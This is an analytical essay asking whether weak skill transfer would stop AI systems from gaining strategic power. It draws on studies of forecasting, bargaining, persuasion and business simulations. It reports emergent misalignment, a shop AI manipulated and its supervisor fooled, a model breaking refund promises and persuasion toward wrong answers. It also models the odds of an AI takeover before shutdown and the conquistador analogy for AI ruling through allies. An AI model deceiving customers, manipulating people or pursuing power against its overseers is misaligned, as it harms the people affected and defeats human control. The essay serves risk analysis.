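Training a model directly on many things may be less of a problem than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on all six areas together, and it did about as well in each area as a model trained only on that area, and sometimes better. Both had practised the same number of problems in the area, so adding the other areas did little harm. However, six is a small number of areas, and a computer could mark the answers in all of them.

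These results partly support step 3 of the transfer argument, that an AI system's skill will stay close to its training. Training on one task improves performance on others, but unevenly, and sometimes hardly at all on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The results give little support to step 4, that developers cannot train a system in every skill that power requires, because with direct practice, models learned even the puzzles that training on other tasks had not helped them solve.

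### Levers and doors

Transfer can also happen through in-context learning. Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grounding Before Generalizing* by giving four AI models a puzzle that other researchers had given to people in 2018. A room has seven levers and a locked door. In each attempt, the player pushes two levers and then tries the door. Three combinations open it, and the player has 30 attempts to find all of them.

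There are 42 ways to choose two different levers in order, but all three solutions in a room share either their first lever or their last. Suppose a player knows that the solutions share their first lever, and discovers that pushing lever A and then lever B opens the door. The player now only needs to try A followed by each of the other five levers.

People who had already solved rooms with the same pattern needed fewer attempts in a new room, where the levers had different positions and colours. Xiang and colleagues gave the models a written list of the solutions to an earlier room instead. The table shows the average number of attempts.

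| Player | Without earlier solutions | With earlier solutions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.66 | 13.85 | 33% fewer |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.08 | 7.33 | 19% fewer |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 15.74 | 12.92 | 18% fewer |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.35 | 17.32 | 10% fewer |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.77 | 17.43 | 11% more |

Only the changes for people and Gemini were statistically significant. Each model had about 60 runs per condition, too few to reliably detect an improvement as small as Claude's or DeepSeek's.

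People benefited from the start, finding their first solution in about 5 attempts instead of 9, while no model found its first solution significantly faster. But once Gemini had found one solution in the new room, it needed only 1.13 attempts on average to find the next, compared with 3.30 without the list. One attempt is the minimum, so Gemini must have been using the pattern. Xiang and colleagues conclude that people carry an abstract pattern into a new room, whereas models have to connect it to the new levers before they can use it. They consider this a difference in kind, not just in degree.

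The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because people had found the earlier solutions themselves while the models only read about them. People had therefore practised exploring rooms, in addition to learning the pattern. That practice could explain why they found the first solution faster, especially since the pattern helps most after a player has found one solution. A fairer test would let the models solve the earlier rooms too, or give people only the written list.

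Gemini also had less room to improve. Without help, it needed fewer attempts than people did with earlier experience. It also found all three solutions every time, while only 65% of people without earlier experience did. Finding all three takes at least three attempts. If we count only the attempts above that minimum, people reduced theirs by 39% and Gemini by 29%, so the gap is smaller than it first appears.

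The form of the puzzle also affected performance. The models in the table read a written description of the room. When Xiang and colleagues added pictures, GPT-5.2 needed 24.10 attempts instead of 15.77, though it had no less information. GPT-5.2 also did much better in rooms where the solutions shared their first lever than in rooms where they shared their last, while people did about equally well in both. An opponent might be able to exploit weaknesses like these.

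These results modestly support Sutskever's claim that people generalise better than AI models do. But for strategic power, how well a system performs matters more than how much it gained from training on earlier tasks, because a rival who improves by a third may still lose to a machine that started far ahead.

### How dispositions spread

Training can also change how a model tends to act, not just what it is able to do, and these changes sometimes spread much further than the training would suggest. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave some malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as recommending that AI enslave humanity. This did not happen when the users in the training examples had asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. So the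 cause seems to have been what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, rather than the code itself.

Good dispositions can also transfer between tasks. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This nearly eliminated the models' own misbehaviour in a test involving fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not behaviour in separate audits.

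But such results are not dependable. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow situations. A disposition may sometimes spread easily because pretraining has taught the model to imitate many kinds of character, so a little training can change which one it adopts. We therefore can't infer from the spread of a disposition that a difficult skill would spread as far.

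### Evidence from larger models

Most experiments on skill transfer use small open models, because outside researchers can't retrain the leading companies' models and large training runs are expensive. Tan and colleagues saw little sign that larger models transfer more. After mathematics training, programming and science scores stayed nearly flat at every size they tested, up to 72 billion weights. They could not test the sizes that leading companies use.

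Stronger models provide some indirect evidence. Stojanovski and colleagues tested leading models from early 2025 on difficult versions of their puzzles. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.5% and 59.5%, while Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had not been trained as reasoning models, scored about 41%. This suggests that training a model to reason improves its performance on many kinds of puzzle. But the models came from different companies and differed in other ways, and some of the companies may have trained on similar puzzles.

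Leading companies also train on many kinds of task together, while most of these experiments use only one. Variety seems to help a little. Feng and colleagues trained a separate model on each of their three games and another on all three. The model trained on all three averaged 47% across nine tests, compared with 45 or 46% for the others. But three simple games are much less varied than the tasks a large company can supply. To measure transfer in a leading model, a company could leave one skill, such as negotiation, out of post-training and compare the result with a model that had practised it.

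## How AI models perform on the tasks that power depends on

Outsiders can measure how well the leading companies' models forecast, bargain, persuade and carry out long projects, and look for evidence of where those skills came from. They can't run clean transfer experiments, because they rarely know exactly what the models were trained on. If the transfer argument is right, general models should do badly at tasks that nobody trained them for, and developers should struggle to train them for those tasks directly.

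### Forecasting

In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). AI systems rose quickly in the rankings. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that a bot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 in the summer of 2025, and one built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring of 2026. But these bots were simpler than the systems specialist companies enter, and luck helps decide who wins a single contest.

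A series of tournaments called FutureEval gives a fairer comparison. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. For most questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for what happened)

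If the professionals give an event a 60% chance, the bots give it 49%, and it happens, the bots score about −20. The table's results for the latest season come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the rest come from Metaculus. The last interval is an estimate from Wilson's p-value.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
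| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer result is a statistical tie, but it is consistent with a real gap of up to six points in either direction, which is like one side giving an outcome a 56.5% chance where the other gives it 60%. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine of ten in the spring.

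ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Always answering 50% would score 50, and always being certain and right would score 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores of 68.9 for a typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for an ordinary person and just over 61 for general models with no special tuning. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust for differences in question difficulty. It warns in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that this adjustment grows less reliable over time.

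Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the market price. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters did worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it. Copying the price would therefore have beaten most of them, so a high score on these questions is weak evidence of independent judgement.

Claims about making money from forecasts are harder to assess. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) reports that an AI predicted company earnings more accurately than analysts 40 times out of 50. That would almost never happen by chance, but companies usually earn slightly more than analysts forecast, so a program that raised every estimate a little might also win most of the time. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), one founder says an AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction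 market in seven months, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about their results.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. A tie between bots and professionals does not refute that prediction. The gap closed from spring 2025 to spring 2026 and then barely moved, as we would expect if people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict. But the two seasons of 2026 are only months apart, and each is too noisy to reveal a lead of a few points. The bots may also be competing against professionals who use AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant made human forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate.

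AI forecasts that are only as accurate as human ones could still change who has power, because they are so cheap. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. The best forecasting bots in autumn 2025 cost their makers about $1.40 per question.

### Where the forecasting skill came from

Most of AI models' forecasting ability seems to have come from general training. The bot that won Metaculus's forecasting tournament in early 2025 was OpenAI's general model o1, given a short prompt and a summary of the news. Across the tournament's first four seasons, the choice of model affected a bot's results more than anything else its makers did.

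Specialised work now matters more. In the spring of 2026, none of Metaculus's own simple bots reached the top ten. The leading systems usually put a general model inside a "scaffold", a program that makes it search for evidence, consider the question several times and average its answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Developers can also train models to forecast. One company trained an open model with 120 billion weights on questions whose answers were already known, and the model matched Google's much stronger Gemini 3 Pro in tests on past questions. Alexander thinks general models are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

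We can't call all of this forecasting skill far transfer, because pretraining includes a great deal of news and history, and some companies may have trained their models on forecasting questions. But models built mainly for conversation, mathematics and programming became good forecasters with little extra help. This counts against a strict version of step 3 of the transfer argument, the claim that an AI system's skill will stay close to its training.

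AI models' skill is less certain on conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions. The researchers Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse than the best superforecasters.

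This weakness matters because every plan relies on a prediction of what would happen if someone carried it out. A planner also has to judge whether an action caused what followed. If companies tend to cut prices when demand is weak, falling profits after a price cut don't show that the cut was a mistake. Researchers can't replay history to check such judgements, so the institute is using a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

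AI systems have also been poor at forecasting AI itself. In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems. That summer, top human and AI forecasters had given only a 5% chance that this would happen by the end of the year.

### Bargaining over a price

Negotiation gives a clearer comparison between general and direct training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen model with 30 billion weights to buy products from another AI model. The buyer had a secret budget and the seller a secret minimum price. When a deal was possible, the buyer's reward was:

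(budget − price paid) ÷ (budget − seller's minimum)

If the buyer can spend up to $50 and the seller will accept as little as $30, paying $35 earns the buyer a reward of 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. Failing to agree earns zero, and offering more than the budget loses a full point.

The model practised on 802 products. It first learned to open with very low offers, and sellers began to walk away. It then raised its offers a little, and later lowered them again while keeping the seller talking for longer. By the end it reached a deal about 90% of the time. For one product with a list price of $70 and a budget of $56, the untrained model opened at $50 and eventually offered its whole budget. The trained model opened at $10, claimed it could go no higher than $30, and bought the product at that price.

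Liu and colleagues then tested it on 128 new products, against several kinds of seller. The table gives the average reward.

| Seller | Trained model | Same model, untrained | GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as in training | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Told to plead for more money | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.38 |
| Told to insult the buyer | 0.50 | −0.16 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4, which was new to the trained model | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.18 |
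| Told to refuse nearly every offer | 0.12 | −0.37 | 0.00 |

This result supports the sceptics on transfer. GPT-5.4 is far better than the small model at most things, but its skill at mathematics and programming did not make it a tough buyer. It closed as many deals as the trained model but captured only about 44% of the possible savings in them, compared with 84% for the trained model. General ability helped somewhat. GPT-5.4 did better with extended reasoning than without it, and a Qwen model with 235 billion weights scored 0.11 without special training.

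The same result counts against the sceptics' claim, in step 4 of the transfer argument, that developers cannot train a system in every skill that power requires. A fairly short course of practice raised a small model's score from almost nothing to nearly twice that of a leading model. What it learned also carried over to new products and a stronger seller, though that is near transfer.

GPT-5.4's low score may be partly because companies train their assistants to be agreeable, and agreeable buyers pay too much. If so, GPT-5.4 might bargain much harder after a little training or with a different prompt, and the experiment would measure how it tends to act more than what it can do.

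Direct training can give mixed results, because it depends on a reward that measures the right thing as well as on the supply of practice. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller Qwen models in two stages. Imitating example negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but made them close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then brought the number of deals back up but lost some of the gains. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad price. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model lost points for a bad deal, so walking away from one gave a better score.

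Bergemann and colleagues also ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The most successful model opened with extreme demands and then gave ground carefully. It got the largest share of the gains and reached agreement most often. As a buyer, the most accommodating model got the smallest share and reached agreement least often. Leading models differ in bargaining skill even without training for the test.

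### Knowing the right move and making it

Models sometimes fail at strategy even when the relevant knowledge is available to them. In one kind of auction, everyone submits a secret bid and the winner pays the second-highest bid. The best policy is to bid what the item is worth to you, since a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks losing a bargain. Economics textbooks explain this, so the explanation is probably in the models' pretraining data. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two models in this kind of auction. One bid its true value in all 30 auctions, while the other usually came close but bid its exact value only 3.3% of the time.

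Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied the network activity of models playing games with hidden information, including poker. They trained probes, which are simple statistical tools, to estimate hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from that activity. They also asked the models to state their own estimates. The probes were more accurate in four of five comparisons, so the networks contained information that the models did not report.

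The models also often failed to act on that information. Suppose move A pays 10 points if the opponent plays left and nothing otherwise, while move B always pays 4. A player who thinks left is 70% likely should choose A, which is worth 7 points on average. Sobotka and colleagues found that the models would have had higher payoffs in about 95% of games if they had chosen the best move given the decoded estimates. The models gave too much weight to an opponent's first and latest moves, and their estimates became less consistent as a game went on.

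The main experiments used open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. In the repeated games, the models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't use the written reasoning that leading models rely on. The results probably understate what a leading model can do. They also suggest that direct practice helped so much in bargaining partly because a model that already has most of the information it needs may only have to learn to act on it, much as people who had read the fortress story needed only a hint to solve the tumour problem.

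### Persuading people

The largest persuasion study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also found that direct training matters. In the study, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training models specifically to persuade raised their effect on people's views by up to 51%, and better prompts raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to each person made less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

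These were single conversations with volunteers, and they measured stated opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, which is harder. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi et al., 2025) came closer to testing that. People took a quiz in which correct answers earned money, while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer. Claude was more successful than the humans, who were paid for succeeding, even when it argued for wrong answers that cost the quiz takers money.

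This result is some evidence against the prediction, but the stakes were small and the human persuaders were not professionals. Nobody had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general assistant, for the quiz, so it had learned a good deal of persuasive skill from general training.

### Running a shop and facing a crisis

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested whether a model could run a small business. In 2025 Claude managed a shop in Anthropic's office, where it chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts and it sold metal cubes below cost. A second phase, with newer models and better tools, mostly ended the losses. One useful change was to make the model follow a procedure, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

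The shop remained easy to exploit. In late 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* put a version of the shop in its newsroom, where the journalist Joanna Stern and her colleagues argued with the AI until it gave away its stock. When the developers added a second AI to supervise the first, the reporters used forged company documents to undermine the supervisor too. The system lost hundreds of dollars.

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, more than any earlier model. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. Some of the model's methods, such as promising a customer a refund and then not paying it, would cause trouble for a real business.

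In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Although these were general models, they misled opponents about their intentions and reasoned about what the other side believed. But none gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly, and threats led to escalation more often than to concessions. Their reasoning was sophisticated, but it is not clear that they were good at strategy, because beating another model does not show how they would do against an experienced government.

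### Long technical projects

Models have made their clearest progress on long software tasks. The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR (2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and it is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in a little under two years.

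If a plan depends on ten tasks in a row and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole plan would work only about one time in 1,000, unless someone noticed and repaired the failures.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measured how well AI agents did the work that the company's staff gave them. In October 2026 the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of task, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they may not apply to research in general.

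### Distance, feedback or length

Models might lag on a task because it is far from their training, because it gives no clear feedback, or because it takes a long time. The table compares these three explanations with the results.

| Task | Close to common training tasks? | Clear score? | Length | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting ordinary events | Partly | Yes, after a delay | Short | About equal to the best people |
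| Conditional forecasting | Partly | Often none | Short | Probably below the best people |
| Bargaining without special training | No | Yes | Short | Under half of the possible gain |
| Bargaining after special training | Yes | Yes | Short | About three-quarters of the possible gain |
| Persuasion in one conversation | Partly | Yes, from surveys or choices | Short | Above paid amateurs |
| Running a simulated business | No | Yes | Long | Well below a good strategy |
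| Software tasks with checkable answers | Yes | Yes | Up to 27 hours | Half completed |

Distance from training explains the poor bargaining of general models, but it can't be the whole explanation. Forecasting elections has little in common with programming, yet general models learned to do it well. OpenAI's agents had their lowest success rate at a kind of programming, which is among the things that models practise most. (Code that must fit into a company's own large systems may still differ a lot from a typical exercise.)

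An explanation based on feedback fits more of the results. Nobody can score a forecast of what would have happened if the other party had won an election, and models do worse at conditional forecasting than at ordinary forecasting. Where researchers could supply a good score, as in bargaining and persuasion, direct training worked quickly. When the score was badly designed, training improved one part of the skill at the expense of another. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks, which also supports this explanation.

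Length seems to matter as well. Models running a simulated business had a clear score, the bank balance, but still fell well short of a good strategy. Long tasks also tend to delay feedback, so these results can't fully separate the effect of length from that of missing feedback. The best available reading is that these two factors cause most of the lag, while distance from training matters most where developers have not yet supplied any practice. That reading weakens the transfer argument, which depends on distance, and fits better with the view of Hugh-Jones, who doubts that anyone can supply enough good practice, since a long campaign for power has a clear result only at the end and nobody can run it thousands of times.

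### What the contests leave out

Forecasting tournaments use questions about events that nobody is manipulating to mislead forecasters, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. In a struggle for power, opponents hide their plans and plant false information, so a forecaster who had done well in tournaments might do much worse.

Most of the other opponents were machines or people with little reason to resist. The sellers in the bargaining experiments were AI models, and Liu and colleagues kept the seller's policy fixed while the buyer trained. A person who had seen the same $10 opening offer several times would learn to ignore it. The most adaptable opponents in any of these tests were those in the newsroom shop, and they beat it easily, though the models in it are now about a year old.

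These studies leave out institutions almost entirely. The leaders in Payne's simulation had no generals who might disobey, no parliament and no voters. The people in the persuasion studies had agreed to sit through the conversation, whereas a bank manager can end a call, ask a colleague or demand a signature. The closest the studies come to an institution that can refuse is the seller who rejected nearly every offer. Against that seller, the trained buyer's reward fell from 0.77 to 0.12.

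The tests also leave out some of an AI system's advantages. The models usually worked alone, with little or no practice at the particular task, and could not try thousands of approaches on different people and keep the best. Most were public models, and the leading companies have stronger ones they have not released.

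## Whether weak transfer would limit AI power if it held

Step 3 of the transfer argument claims that an AI system's skill always stays close to the tasks developers trained it on. Even if that is true, step 5, that AI capability will not spread into strategic power, may be false. Weak transfer would justify step 5 only if it capped AI power, so that no system ever gained enough to overcome people who resisted it. It might instead merely delay that power until developers had trained enough skills, or change which powers come first, so that a system was superb at breaking into computers years before it could run a political campaign.

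### Fifty fields

Suppose that gaining power takes expert skill in 50 fields, from contract law to logistics. Suppose also that each field takes 5,000 hours of practice and that nothing learned in one helps with another. One person would need 250,000 hours, or 125 working years of 2,000 hours each, so weak transfer would limit how much power a single person could gain.

A government can avoid this by employing 50 people, who train at the same time and finish in two and a half years. A developer can also train a model in all 50 fields at once. If the model needed the same 5,000 hours per field but trained day and night, it would finish in about seven months. The bigger difference is that a government that wants 1,000 such teams has to train 50,000 people, which takes 250 million hours, while a developer trains once and copies the result.

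These figures are only assumptions, and they make the developer's task look easier than it is by treating every field alike. Models often need far more practice than people do. Computers can supply it in programming, but not in running a central bank, where the effects of a decision take years to appear. If developers can arrange practice in only 45 of the 50 fields, the system becomes an expert in those and stays a novice in the other five. Whether that limits its power depends on whether its plan can avoid those five fields, whether it can get help with them, and how good its opponents are at them.

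### Training, pooling and buying skills

Training a model directly on a known task can be easy. *How to game the METR plot* explains how a developer could raise its score on METR's time-horizon test. Many of the test's tasks came from a collection whose documentation describes each one, so a developer could generate similar practice data or pay a data company to produce it. Targeted practice can therefore raise the scores without making a model more capable in general, which is a good reason to distrust them. But a model that had practised only breaking into computers would still be dangerous to anyone with a computer. The bargaining experiments also showed that a short course of practice can be enough for a model to overtake a much stronger general one.

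Developers can also pool many copies of a model. OpenAI used up to 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. That is at most 880,000 hours of work, or 440 working years for one person. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars". At $5 million, each agent would have cost about $6 an hour.

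This is better evidence that pooling effort works than that pooling different skills does. All the agents were working on mathematics, and according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), OpenAI's researchers helped by passing useful ideas from one group of agents to another. The agents also used Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. A team of specialists in law, finance and politics would have no comparable way to check which of its members was wrong.

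Finally, a system can use a few skills to obtain others. A system good at making money could pay lawyers, lobbyists and engineers, and one good at software could build tools for jobs it did badly itself. Skill at AI research, Bostrom's example, could make all later training faster. Paying for skills is risky, though, because employees can refuse an order or go to the police, and banks can trace large payments.

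### How fast developers can add skills

If weak transfer only causes a delay, we need to know how long it would last. Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

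The main measurement, an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A skill that models would have needed four years to become good at at the old pace would now take about two. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, although AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

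The pace could rise further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Research depends on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of each, so doubling it with the same computing power takes four times as much work. Cotra also allows for new ideas becoming harder to find, and estimates a speed-up of perhaps ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. If the acceleration caused further acceleration, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year.

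Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more computing power too. Tadepalli uses a similar formula, borrowed from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

By this formula, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays the same, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half after allowing for the extra computing power. This would make the delay easier to control, because governments could restrict the computing power that companies use for research.

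METR's estimate has serious limits. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Outsiders can't properly check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

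The index also measures general progress on tasks with clear answers, not the time it takes to add a completely new skill. It is a reason to expect short delays for skills that a computer can score, but we have no comparable measurement for political judgement.

### No practice runs

A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that nobody can train a system to take power. A developer can't have a model attempt a thousand coups and reward the ones that work. A real attempt may take years, and its result is hard to interpret, because a coup may succeed through good planning or because the army was already tired of the president. Opponents also learn from each attempt, and they would have their own AI tools. With so little chance to practise, the system would have to rely on transfer from other tasks.

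This is the sceptics' best answer, and it fits the evidence that models lag where nobody can score their work quickly. A developer could train a model to do very well at every measurable part of a plan and still not know whether the model could carry out the whole plan against people trying to stop it.

Opposition also makes repeated attempts less useful. Suppose each attempt by an AI system to take control of a company has a 1% chance of success. If failure has no consequences, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Now suppose each attempt also has a 10% chance of alerting people who then shut the system down. Its chance of succeeding before they do is about 9%, even with unlimited attempts. OpenAI's agents could try thousands of bad ideas about fluid flow because their failures didn't lead anyone to stop them.

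However, a system could get much of the relevant practice from lawful work, even if nobody intended it as practice for taking power. Companies may want AI to negotiate with suppliers, win customers from competitors, lobby politicians and advise election campaigns. All of these tasks involve real opponents and slow, ambiguous feedback. Politicians and generals learn in much the same way, by rising through a party or an army over decades. An AI system could do such work in thousands of places at once, and its developer could train the next version on the records.

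Weak transfer would be a problem for the defenders too. No government has experience of resisting a hostile AI system, and if skills transfer poorly, experience with human spies and fraudsters may be less useful than officials expect. But the defenders already control the banks, the army and the electricity supply, and may only need to refuse to cooperate, so inexperience on both sides probably favours them.

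### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small groups have sometimes quickly taken power over much larger societies. In a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo uses three such cases to argue that an AI takeover is less implausible than people often think.

| Leader | Own force | Opponent | Result | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men in 1519, and about 1,000 at the final assault | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Took the capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1521 | 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, and smallpox |
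| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers in 1532 | The Inca empire, which was larger still | Spain controlled the region by 1572 | A civil war, a plague and local allies |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | Rich states around the Indian Ocean, some with more cannons than he had | Had taken key ports by 1513 | Better ships, local allies and support from Portugal |

Kokotajlo doubts that better weapons alone explain these results. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors and taught them to use it, they probably would not have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better. Kokotajlo thinks the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. Pizarro promised to come in peace,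 then ambushed the Inca emperor and took him hostage.

Cortés's conquest of Mexico seems at first to be strong evidence against the "no practice runs" argument, because he had not rehearsed it. He knew very little about Mexico when he landed and learned about its politics as he went.

But Kokotajlo himself attributes the conquerors' skill to experience "with this sort of thing", which the locals lacked. Pizarro could learn from Cortés. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Cortés himself had taken part in the conquest of Cuba. The Portuguese had spent more than a century sailing around Africa, taking ports and building forts. If this explanation is right, the conquests are examples of near transfer and support the sceptics, because people with practice beat people without it.

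Kokotajlo accepts that an AI system would presumably have no experience of taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence might provide the same benefit. The two sides disagree about whether it would, and the conquests can't settle that question.

Some readers of the essay also questioned how much skill the conquests required, because they thought disease was the main cause. One recommended *1493*, a popular history, in support. Kokotajlo read it and was not persuaded. Smallpox spread only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the capital, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. He still had to fight a huge army to take the city. Disease played no part in Afonso's success. The case for skill is therefore good for Afonso and reasonable for Cortés, but weaker for Pizarro, who arrived when plague and civil war had already damaged the empire.

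The sources are also a problem. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire*, an article in a student history journal, that the Spaniards' letters and memoirs present the conquest as a just war and treat the local people as childlike. Writers trying to justify the conquest would naturally describe clever Spaniards outwitting naive locals, whether or not it happened that way. In the final assault, Cortés's allies outnumbered his Spaniards by at least 80 to 1. Many of them resented Aztec rule and had their own reasons to fight, so we could almost as well call the war a local rebellion with Spanish help. On that reading, much of the skill belonged to people who had known the Aztecs all their lives.

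In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion. He argues only that such conquests are "occasionally possible". Three successes are enough to show that, but not to show how often a small force would win. Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors had few failures, but some of their failures were terrible. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took an expedition to Florida in 1528, and only four of the roughly 300 men who marched inland survived.

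Cortés's allies may be the most useful part of the comparison. He did not need to know everything about Mexico, because they knew the country and wanted the same enemy gone. Kokotajlo imagines a similar route for AI, in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers. A system that took this route could rely on its allies' local knowledge and political experience, so weak transfer would limit it much less. But it would still need to choose its allies well and keep them loyal, which are skills it might not have practised.

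An AI system would also face better-informed opponents than the Aztecs, who had no experience of Europeans. People build and test AI systems and can read about their past failures. One reader asked why we don't see more such takeovers today, and suggested that international law or a leading nation might punish anyone who tried. A modern company or small country can turn to courts and allies of a kind the Aztec and Inca empires didn't have.

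### What is left of the transfer argument

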